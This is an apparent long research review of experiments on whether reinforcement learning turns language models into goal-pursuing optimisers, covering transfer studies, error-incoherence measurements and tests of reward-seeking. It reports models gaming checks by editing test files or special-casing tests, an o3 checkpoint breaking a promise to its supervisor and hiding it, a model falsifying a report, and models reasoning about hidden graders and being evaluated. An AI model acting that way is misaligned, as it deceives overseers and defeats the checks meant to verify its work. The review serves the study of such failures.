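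The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can add new abilities comes from *ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual on a wide variety of tasks, and regularly reset the reference copy that limits how far the model can drift. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded every time, while the base model never did, however many attempts it was given. Verma's run didn't use this method, so it doesn't contradict the result.

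Byrnes suggests how Liu's finding and Yue's could both be right. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so nobody will ever see it succeed. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the chance of completing the task becomes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The model can now complete a task that was previously out of reach, although it could already get each step right some of the time.

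By the same arithmetic, a coverage test reveals less as tasks get longer. The table gives the per-step success rate a model needs to average one success in 256 attempts.

| Steps in the task | Success rate needed at each step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 100 | 95% |

Failing a one-step problem 256 times suggests that the model lacks the idea needed to solve it, but a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would also be likely to fail a 100-step task 256 times. A better test for long tasks would start the base model partway through a successful solution and measure how often it takes an acceptable next step.

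For anyone affected by what the system does, going from 10⁻²⁰ to 36% is a new ability. By Yudkowsky's measure, the increase is about 65 bits, although imitation still accounts for more if the baseline is random text. Byrnes's example supports the view that reinforcement learning works with steps learned from human text. It is less reassuring about what those steps can add up to, because a long enough chain of familiar steps can produce a plan that nobody has thought of.

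Reinforcement learning can't raise the success rate directly from 10⁻²⁰ to 36%, because there would be no successes to reward. Training could start with two-step tasks, which this base model would complete 1% of the time, and move to longer ones as the steps become reliable. This works only if reliability learned on short tasks carries over to long ones, so the 20-step example depends on some transfer.

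### Small changes to the weights

Another way to judge what training added is to measure how much it changed the network. Verma found that the share of weights RLVR updates, often said to be only 5 to 30%, depends on what counts as a change. With a threshold of 1% of the typical spread of the weights in the same part of the network, no weight in either of two trained models counted as changed. Training had made tiny adjustments throughout the network instead of rewriting one part of it.

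The effects on the text were much more concentrated. Verma took 2,048 tokens of mathematical reasoning by the base model and measured how much training had changed the probability of each. Half of the total change fell on 5% of the tokens, and nearly all of it fell on tokens the base model had been relatively uncertain about. These are often the points where a solution could go in different directions. This fits Byrnes's view that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model better at choosing when to use moves it already has.

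But a small change to the weights can have a large effect, so the distance they move is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. The same trained model had gained 2.1 points on problems like those in its training, but its score on AIME fell from 45.8% to 22.2% when it reasoned at length. Verma also trained a version through a small add-on, leaving the original weights unchanged, and it scored 46.7%.

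In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) asked how close a pretrained model is to better versions of itself. They added random noise to all its weights, tested the result on some training problems, and repeated this thousands of times. They then kept the best 50 variants and combined their answers by vote. On models with up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO with the same training compute. Choosing the best 50 of 5,000 applies only about 6.6 bits of selection, so improved models must be very common near the original. Improved models became more common as model size grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The method found almost no improved models around a network without pretraining.

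The comparison favours random guessing, because the main results compare its 50 votes with a single answer from PPO or GRPO. When PPO and GRPO also had 50 votes, they reached about 79% on an arithmetic puzzle, while a run with 2,000 random variants of the same model reached 70%. On school word problems, 19.0 points of random guessing's gain came only from better formatting of answers that were already correct, and 12.3 came from problems that the original model had got wrong. Part of GRPO's gain on these problems also came from better formatting.

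The variants that did best on one task usually did worse on others. If post-training only has to find nearby specialists like these, it can raise test scores without producing a general method. Gan and Isola also found that gains levelled off as they made more guesses. They leave open whether dramatically new skills require a more directed search further away.

### Gains from random rewards

A model can improve even when the reward carries no information. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model with extra training in mathematics. The researchers trained it with six rewards and measured the gain on 500 mathematics problems.

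| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +24.6 |
| The model's own most common answer | +23.2 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | +21.4 |
| Only incorrect answers | +21.2 |
| Putting the answer in the required box | +19.8 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | +15.8 |

Telling the model which answers were right was worth only 3.4 points more than rewarding it for wrong ones.

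The explanation is that training reinforced a method the model already used. In about 65% of its solutions, the model reasoned by writing code and predicting the output, without running anything. This method worked unusually well for this model, and training with uninformative rewards raised its share above 90%. Random rewards should raise and lower a method's probability equally, but GRPO caps each change in proportion to the token's current probability. With the usual 20% cap, a token at 80% can rise to 96%, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. The cap therefore restricts rare behaviour more than common behaviour, so training shifts the model towards what it already does most. Tests with the cap removed supported this explanation.

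Random rewards didn't help Llama or OLMo, two other families of open models, which lacked such an effective habit. Interconnects also suggests that Qwen's developers may have trained it on problems very similar to the test questions but with different numbers. This weakens much of the evidence on both sides, because Yue, Chen, Cai, Verma, and Gan and Isola all relied heavily on Qwen models.

The results fit the theory that such training is mainly elicitation, or drawing out abilities that a model already has. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that gains on checkable tasks were largely in place after training on only 1,000 prompts, which also fits the theory. But even if elicitation explains these results, they don't show that reinforcement learning can do nothing else. Interconnects argues that academic experiments use far less compute than the leading laboratories do, and that training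 with more compute should eventually teach models new behaviour, as it did for programs that play Go.

### Transfer to other subjects and formats

A general optimiser should be able to use what it learns on one kind of problem to solve others. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested 14 open models on 16 benchmarks and compared each with its version before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 3.57 points in the subjects that training had covered and fell by 1.48 points in others.

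Individual models varied widely around these averages. One programming model gained 30.1 points at programming and lost 23.3 elsewhere. Another model, trained on mathematics and programming, gained 30.0 points in those subjects and 46.3 in others. The gain in other subjects probably arose because the original model often failed to answer in a usable form and training fixed this. Practice at algebra is unlikely to have improved its reasoning about law or medicine that much.

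The researchers therefore ran a more controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area: mathematics, programming or general reasoning. No copy improved significantly outside its own area, and the mathematics and programming copies got significantly worse there. From both studies, Hu and colleagues concluded that mathematics and programming help each other, because both involve precise steps, but that neither reliably helps with law, finance or medicine. Training on less structured subjects, however, did carry over to mathematics and programming.

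This conflicts with jbetker's report of gains in law, biology and economics from training on mathematics and programming. Scale may explain the difference. The models in Hu's study had at most 8 billion parameters, and better reasoning habits can't help much on legal questions if a model has little knowledge of law.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, found more transfer when the answer format changed but the subject stayed similar. They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on problems whose answers were equations, matrices, sets and similar objects. Scores rose by 7.5 to 17.5% on AIME, where answers are whole numbers, and by 12.3 to 25.5% on a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The training problems covered university mathematics and physics, so these gains are evidence of transfer between answer formats more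 than between fields.

They also found signs that strong models depend on the format of a question. When they removed the answer options from multiple-choice problems, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, and that of a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters fell from 69.3% to 55.6%. Some drop is natural, because options help anyone. But in the example they examined, the Qwen model had relied partly on working backwards from the options, a habit that suits multiple-choice questions. Without the options, it made false assumptions and missed a valid case.

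One recent result suggests that RLVR's advantage over training on worked solutions may shrink as models grow. *LUMOS* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters, trained by RLVR, scored 74.3% on unseen school mathematics problems and 66.6% on problems from its training data. The model had evidently done more than memorise the answers, although the unseen problems may also have been easier. At 32 billion parameters, RLVR's advantage was much smaller, and *LUMOS* suggests that the remaining advantage is mostly more efficient sampling. Two model sizes are too few to project this trend to models many times larger.

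All these experiments change the subject or the format, but the goal is always to give the correct answer. So they don't test johnswentworth's prediction that a general-purpose searcher will cope well with a new goal in a familiar setting. A model could do badly at law because it lacks legal knowledge and still be good at pursuing new goals in software.

The leading laboratories don't appear to have published controlled transfer studies of their current models. Outsiders can rarely run such studies because they need the model from before reinforcement learning, which companies seldom release. Results from small Qwen models can't show what happens in frontier models, which are trained with far more compute and on more varied tasks, and some of which have already solved open problems in mathematics.

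### Learning to explore

An optimiser in an unfamiliar situation has to try things before it knows what works. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this, using a simple game in which a model has 50 turns to press buttons that give different average rewards. A good player tries every button and then concentrates on the best.

Before any reinforcement learning on the game, the models settled too early on the best button they had tried so far. With 20 buttons, even the largest model, which had 27 billion parameters, left 55% of them untried. The main problem was that it didn't act on what it knew. When asked to calculate which button a standard exploration algorithm would choose, it was right 87% of the time, but it then usually pressed a familiar button.

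Reinforcement learning reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. After 30,000 updates, a model with 2 billion parameters tried 12% more of the buttons in games it had not seen in training. Adding a reward for each new button it tried raised the share tried from 50% to 70%. Training on demonstrations by the standard algorithm worked even better, bringing the model close to that algorithm's performance.

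These models are old and small, and 50 turns gave them little time to explore 20 buttons. But they learned to explore more when exploration led to higher reward, and more still when the researchers rewarded it directly. Training agents on long tasks that involve finding out what works is therefore likely to make them better at it.

### Are language models still mostly imitators?

Byrnes cites several of these experiments to support his claim that today's models owe most of their abilities to imitation. He thinks reinforcement learning also contributes a lot, but far less than imitation does.

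Byrnes's theoretical argument is that RLVR gives a model much less information than learning to predict text does. Every token provides feedback in text prediction, whereas a whole RLVR attempt is only marked pass or fail, which provides at most one bit. If the model passes 5% of the time, the average is 0.29 bits per attempt, and an attempt may take thousands of tokens. Byrnes estimates that even if RLVR used half of all training compute, it might provide only 0.01% of the information.

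He also points out that models' written reasoning is still readable. RLVR rewards the answer, so nothing in the method itself keeps the reasoning in plain language. If this training had transformed the models, he would expect their reasoning to have drifted much further towards gibberish. Companies also still pay for material for models to imitate, such as experts' worked solutions, which they would be unlikely to do if automatic checking could replace it.

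Critics have replied to each part of this argument. They argue that the amount of information is a poor measure of importance, because a few bits can matter more than billions of others. Knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes up space in a network but has no bearing on safety, while a general method of reasoning, or a disposition to pursue goals, might take up very little. A programmer can write a complete reinforcement learning algorithm in about 500 lines. Byrnes agrees that facts about bakeries are irrelevant, but says that imitation also teaches goal-like behaviour. A base model will continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once it has tools, the same prediction can become an action.

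Laboratories' spending is harder to interpret. Outsiders guess that RLVR takes 20% or more of training compute. Companies presumably spend on each method until another dollar would do more good elsewhere, so the last dollar spent on reinforcement learning should be worth about as much to them as the last dollar spent on imitation. Byrnes answers that much of what a model learns from text has no commercial value, while RLVR targets the skills that customers pay for. A company could get the same skills more cheaply by imitating a model that already has them, but somebody has to train that model first. Byrnes's answer explains the spending, but it also implies that companies place the highest value, relative to its size, on the part of training that selects for success.

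The argument from readable reasoning seems the weakest. A mathematician's notes can be readable even though the insight behind them came from years of practice and was never put into words. Likewise, a model could keep writing in ordinary English while the process that chooses each step changes a great deal. Language may also be an efficient way to record intermediate results. Byrnes replies that a total transformation would still be visible in the text, just as a teenager taking a first course in number theory couldn't follow the notes she will write as a professional, even the parts in words. That is a good reason to doubt that RLVR has completely transformed these models, but it doesn't rule out a smaller change to how they choose what to do.

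The line between the two kinds of training is also less clear than the argument suggests. A laboratory can have a person give hints until a model solves a problem, remove the hints from the transcript, and train on the rest. It can also collect successful attempts from several specialised models and train one model to imitate them all. Both methods look like imitation, but the training text comes partly from a search for whatever passes the check.

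The balance matters to Byrnes because he expects imitation and reinforcement learning to produce different kinds of misbehaviour. Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023, which he says had no reinforcement learning, behaved badly in a recognisably human way. He expects reinforcement learning to produce a ruthless pursuit of high scores instead and, as companies do more of it, to dilute the decency that models pick up from human text. He doesn't know how fast this will happen, but he thinks models already show some of this ruthlessness. He also claims that imitation still dominates, so if the comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning done so far was enough to cause that ruthlessness, there is reason to worry about what more will do.

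## Experiments on whether failures are consistent or random

If a model is competently pursuing a wrong goal, its errors should recur when it repeats a task. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues measured how consistent errors were in models from mid-2025. The title comes from a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, who proposed that more intelligent entities behave less coherently.

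Researchers concluded that AI models' failures on long, hard tasks tend to be random, which supports the view that the models are too erratic to optimise a wrong goal. Since then, researchers have mostly debated how to interpret the measurements.

### Bias and variance

The measurement splits a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate these by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and asked it the same question many times. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both totals taken over a whole set of questions:

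error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. Each answer becomes four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and distance is the sum of squared differences. A model that picks B every time has an average answer of (0, 1, 0, 0). Its squared bias is 1 + 1 = 2, and its variance is zero. A model that picks each option equally often averages 0.25 for every option. Its squared bias is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and its variance is also 0.75.

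| Eight attempts (A is correct) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Each option twice | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A five times, the others once each | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The model that is usually right has the highest error-incoherence. With only two options, error-incoherence equals accuracy. If a share p of the answers is right, the squared bias is 2(1 − p)², the variance is 2p(1 − p) and the error is 2(1 − p), so the error-incoherence (variance divided by error) is p. The main results use KL divergence instead of squared distance, but Hägele and colleagues report similar patterns with both.

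### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 attempts per question. The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, which contains hard science problems, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. On SWE-bench, agents tried to fix 500 real software problems, and the team recorded which unit tests each attempt passed. The team also asked safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On one of these, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, but the team chose that example because it was among the most variable.

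When the researchers sorted questions by how long the models reasoned or how many actions the models took, error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. Models reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question to control for difficulty. The longer half of these attempts were about as accurate as the shorter half, but their errors were much less consistent.

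This comparison still doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model's errors more random. A question may have one wrong answer that follows from a quick slip and several others that take a long argument to justify. Longer attempts at that question would then produce more varied errors, whichever model was answering. When the researchers set the length themselves, by giving the models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning therefore looks more like a sign that a model is struggling than a cause of random errors. The cause may not matter much to someone who only wants to predict how a model will fail on a hard task.

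Averaging several attempts removes random errors but not consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of attempts averaged, while the bias stayed the same. Suppose the squared bias is 0.2 and the variance is 0.8:

| Attempts averaged | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
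|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 20% |

On some tasks, little of the error is random, so averaging helps little. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.70 to 0.95 between errors when models estimate unfamiliar quantities. Averaging is also of little use to an agent whose actions can't be undone, such as deleting a file, because the agent can't repeat the action and average the results.

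### Are larger models less consistent?

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, their error-incoherence also fell with size. On the hardest group of questions, it stayed flat or rose, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 didn't.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the data and found that the measure itself could produce this trend. In the KL version, error-incoherence is roughly

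answers that differ from the model's usual answer / answers that are wrong

where the usual answer is the one the model gives most often to that question. Suppose two models each answer ten questions ten times. The smaller model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions and gets the other five right in six attempts out of ten. The larger model always gives the same wrong answer to one question and gets the other nine right in nine attempts out of ten.

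| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 100 | 70 | 19 |
| Answers that differ from the usual one | 20 | 9 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.29 | 0.47 |

The larger model changes its answer less than half as often as the smaller one, but its error-incoherence is higher because it avoids most of the smaller model's consistent mistakes. The released code assigns an error-incoherence of 1.0, the maximum, to a model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine, and 0.125 to one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine.

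Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, including how often two attempts disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families. So larger models are more consistent, even if a growing share of their few remaining errors is random. The reanalysis weakens the finding about length less, because although the ratio tends to rise with accuracy, accuracy was lower on questions that took long reasoning and about equal in the comparison within questions.

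*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) used a different method, comparing each model's probabilities for the next token with those of a stronger model. Variance's share of the squared error rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion, although bias and variance both shrank. But this is variance across the tokens a model might write next, so the study doesn't repeat the test of whether whole answers recur.

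### A network that imitates an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also tried to build a mesa-optimiser on purpose, to see whether a network first learns the right goal or first learns to pursue a goal reliably. They wrote a program that finds the lowest point of

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is a list of four numbers, b is the lowest point, and A sets how sharply the function curves in each direction. The experiment uses a condition number of 50, meaning the function curves 50 times as sharply in its most curved direction as in its least curved. The surface is like a long valley with steep sides, where the steepest way down mostly points across the valley instead of along it.

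The program took small downhill steps of fixed length from 20,000 starting points, and the researchers trained transformers to predict each step, written out as digits. The networhad between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each network then made 2,048 steps from its own predictions, so any mistake changed where its next step began. Larger networks followed the correct path for longer. Bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. The researchers took this to mean that networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

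This is weak evidence about wrong goals. The forum user RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability. A network that stalls halfway down the valley isn't aiming for a different point. The training examples all came from a program with the right goal, so the experiment can't measure how often reinforcement learning produces a competent system with a wrong goal. Each network always chose its most likely token, so the variance is across starting points, not across repeated attempts at the same task.

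The team also gave a theoretical reason to expect random failures. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step according to a rule. Among all dynamical systems, those that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero". This means that a system picked at random would have zero chance of being an optimiser, just as a dart thrown at random has zero chance of hitting a line with no width.

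RobertM replied with an answer written by Claude Opus 4.5, which said that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, and training produces those anyway. Training doesn't pick systems at random. The measure-zero argument therefore supports only the more modest claim that Hägele and colleagues draw from it, that optimisation takes considerable effort to train and needn't be easier to train than other properties. Developers are already making that effort, because customers want agents that can finish long tasks. We can't tell from this argument whether developers will get reliable optimisation before they get the right goal.

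### What random errors leave open

Even if the measurements are right, a ratio doesn't measure the total amount of error. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth. Almost all its error is random, so its error-incoherence is close to 1, but it makes hardly any errors. Its high ratio therefore doesn't show that it is incapable of pursuing a goal. Nor does consistency show that something can pursue a goal, since a rock is perfectly consistent.

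The test would also miss a model that hid its goal. If such a model answered test questions as well as it could, its only errors would be ordinary mistakes, which might well be random. A consistent harmful pattern would appear only when the model acted on its goal.

David Johnston, a commenter, defended the paper's reasoning. Many arguments for risk depend on the assumption that a model's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good goals will. If so, its failures in those situations should be competent and consistent, because a capable system with the wrong goal would still pursue it effectively. Random failures are therefore some evidence against that assumption. But he also thought a well-calibrated summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems.

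Repeated attempts can't rule out the possibility that a model might settle on a different wrong goal each time and then pursue it competently until the end. Johnston thought this would be unstable, because a system that chose its goal at random would be likely to forget it and choose again. But an agent can reread its own transcript, which helps it stick to an early choice. Chakrabarti found something similar with facts. After a model made one unsupported claim, its next claim was more likely to be unsupported too, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. These errors concern facts, not goals, but they show how a chance mistake can affect what follows. If an agent with access to a company's servers pursued a wrong goal in this way, the damage would depend on what it did in that one run, even if the next run would have gone wrong differently.

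One of the paper's authors partly agreed with the critics, accepting that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results implied, especially for superintelligence. A more exact name for the measure would be "cross-sample error-consistency". It doesn't cover how many errors a model makes, or whether errors within one attempt are related. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout, and the revised blog post describes its relationship with model size as inconsistent. The team still concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for.

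That last qualification matters, because Hägele and colleagues don't extend the conclusion to goals that developers do train for, including by mistake. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = distance from behaviour to training objective + distance from training objective to what people intended

They think the second part of the bias was negligible in their tests, where the right answers were well defined. They expect it to dominate when developers train a very capable model on a badly specified objective, because better training reduces variance and the first part of the bias but not the second. A model that reliably did whatever it predicted a grader would reward would fail consistently in this way, so they recommend relatively more work on reward hacking and badly specified goals. The results therefore bear mainly on wrong goals that a model learns from a good check, and they do not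 affect premise 3.

### Newer models and longer tasks

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment exactly on models released in 2026. The closest study is by Graham and colleagues, who asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.4, Opus 5 and Fable 5, the same 175 questions 20 times each. They looked for questions on which a sensible system would have no reason to change its answer, such as whether someone who feels fine after four beers can drive home. Another model then sorted the answers into groups that contradicted each other. The models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

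So recent models rarely contradict themselves on clear questions. But the questions were short, and most of the models answered with reasoning switched off or set low. The study is therefore weak evidence about the long tasks on which Hägele and colleagues found the most randomness.

Models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave were much less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities across its answers when asked who it was. When asked about unintended goals, it claimed in one answer to want maximum power and in another to want a better world. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, but this one is a poor stand-in for a system that steadily pursues a wrong goal. The training may have caused part of the inconsistency by damaging the model, which also lost 16 points on a test of school mathematics.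 Two other models, which had learned a political slant, became about as consistent as the original when Graham and colleagues mixed ordinary examples into their training.

Results on agent reliability are less reassuring. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models repeatedly on two sets of agent tasks. They scored the consistency of an agent's outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is how often it succeeds. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They combined this score with measures of how well agents cope with small changes and predict their own failures. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy.

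Some agent failures recur. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined repeated runs by models from 11 families. On tasks that a model always failed, it tended to take the same wrong path each time. On tasks that it sometimes completed, its runs varied most, and the failed runs usually drifted from the sequence of tools that works. Models that take more steps don't always vary more between runs. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Llama agents took fewer steps on SWE-bench than Claude or Gemini agents but were the least consistent.

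Gradual drift suggests that many random failures may happen simply because the agent loses track of something it read earlier. The forum post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* predicts that this accounts for most of the incoherence on long tasks. It proposes a test to distinguish this from failing to look for information and from having the wrong values. Researchers could rerun tasks that ended badly, repeating the relevant instruction just before the harmful step. If the agent then acts correctly, it had lost track of the instruction. If it still fails, they could prompt it to gather more information before acting. Only failures that persisted after both changes would suggest that the agent has the wrong values.

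## Experiments on what trained models pursue

Hägele and colleagues expected a capable model to fail consistently if it does whatever it predicts a grader will reward. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves just like a model trying to help the user as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

Researchers call this behaviour reward-seeking: choosing actions according to beliefs about what the grader rewards. A high score isn't evidence of reward-seeking because, as Turner argued, reward can also strengthen a habit. A model that skips difficult tests out of habit is reward hacking without reward-seeking. It would probably keep skipping them even if it learned that they no longer counted, whereas a reward-seeker would put its effort elsewhere. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change what a model believes about its grader and check whether its behaviour changes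 accordingly.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint project between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The team fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides, that treated a claim about the grader's preference as an established fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model may not believe an odd claim in a prompt, or it may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

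Their first attempts described one authority at a time, and these failed. In one case, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. It decided that the leadership must support the law, and began to use them. In the same way, a model that cares only about users might copy a grader's taste because it assumes that users share it. The final method avoids this by setting two authorities against each other:

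1. Write about 4,600 documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions, and as many in which users prefer ordinary loops. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on all of them.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

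gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when users prefer them

If the two copies use comprehensions in 70% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users has a negative gap, and a model that ignores both has a gap of zero. For most comparisons the team used log-odds instead of percentages, because changes near 0% or 100% look small in percentages. A rise from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by nine, and so does a rise from 90% to 98.8%.

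To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please. The version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team thinks this version had learned its preference less well, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader. Alternatively, the documents about the grader may be more persuasive than the others. That would distort any single measurement, but it matters less when comparing two versions of the same model.

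### How the gap changed during o3's training

The main experiment made that kind of comparison using four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning that gave OpenAI's o3 its abilities, before any safety training. The team fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. The fourth authority was a fictional EU law. The team then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

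On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest checkpoint and the latest, whichever authority opposed the grader. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the gap changed much less. So the training hadn't simply made the model more responsive to any authority it read about.

The trend was clear on short Python tasks. On programming exercises that the model worked through as an agent, the probability that the gap had grown was only 60% to 81%, depending on the opposing authority. On coding tasks that included a moral dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

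The later checkpoints also mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning, which could widen the gap without any change in what the model pursues. The gap still grew when the team counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. But this check is weak, because on ten of the 14 sets of tasks it kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers.

### Keeping a promise when the grader rewards honesty

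Whether a program uses loops is unimportant, so the team ran a second experiment about honesty. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other version, these preferences were swapped. In the test, an agent needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool. To get them, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool, and it can then finish the task only by breaking that promise.

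| Share of attempts in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. In one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that the unit tests would fail if it stopped. It made the promise and broke it without telling the user. The team found a similar difference between the checkpoints in a task where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

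The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't cause its dishonesty. It mostly stopped breaking its promise when documents led it to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. Someone who tested only the copy that had seen these documents would have thought it fairly trustworthy. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting point, perhaps because all of them drew attention to honesty.

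These results come from a single training run, and OpenAI never released the checkpoints in this form. The o3 that people used had also gone through safety training. The experiment shows how reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on the grader, but it doesn't measure how honest o3 was with its users.

### Models that had learned to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained by RLVR on coding tasks with weak checks. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. The documents were the same as before and didn't mention this or any other trick.

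On short Python tasks, learning to cheat raised gpt-oss-120b's average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points. The average covers comprehensions and loops, and the three opposing authorities. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose much less, from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently got the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed its training more deeply. The documents were also about OpenAI, so they may have had less effect on a model from another company.

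Learning only to edit test files would not explain a change in how a model writes loops, so the result for gpt-oss-120b suggests that it had learned something more general about satisfying graders. Its behaviour after the document training fits this. It hardly ever edited the test files, but in tasks with one impossible test it still passed that test 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the original model. It did so by writing programs that treated the test's input as a special case.

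Højmark and colleagues collect related signs that developers have reported in newer models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that read the model's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader it hadn't mentioned. Anthropic's researchers also suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This is stronger evidence than a transcript because it shows that the representation affected what the model did. METR, which evaluates AI models before release, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

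### When the model suspects a test

In March 2026 OpenAI had already described how o3's reasoning changed over the same training. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model said it was probably in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tasks. It reasoned increasingly about hidden checks and who might read its output, and began to call them "watchers" or a "scoreboard". In at least one test this happened while its reasoning stayed about the same length, so the increase there wasn't just a result of longer reasoning.

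This reasoning depended on what was at stake. In one test, the model read that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it. During training, it talked more and more about being evaluated in this version, but not in a version where a low score would stop deployment. Safety training then reduced such reasoning in some tests and left it almost unchanged in others.

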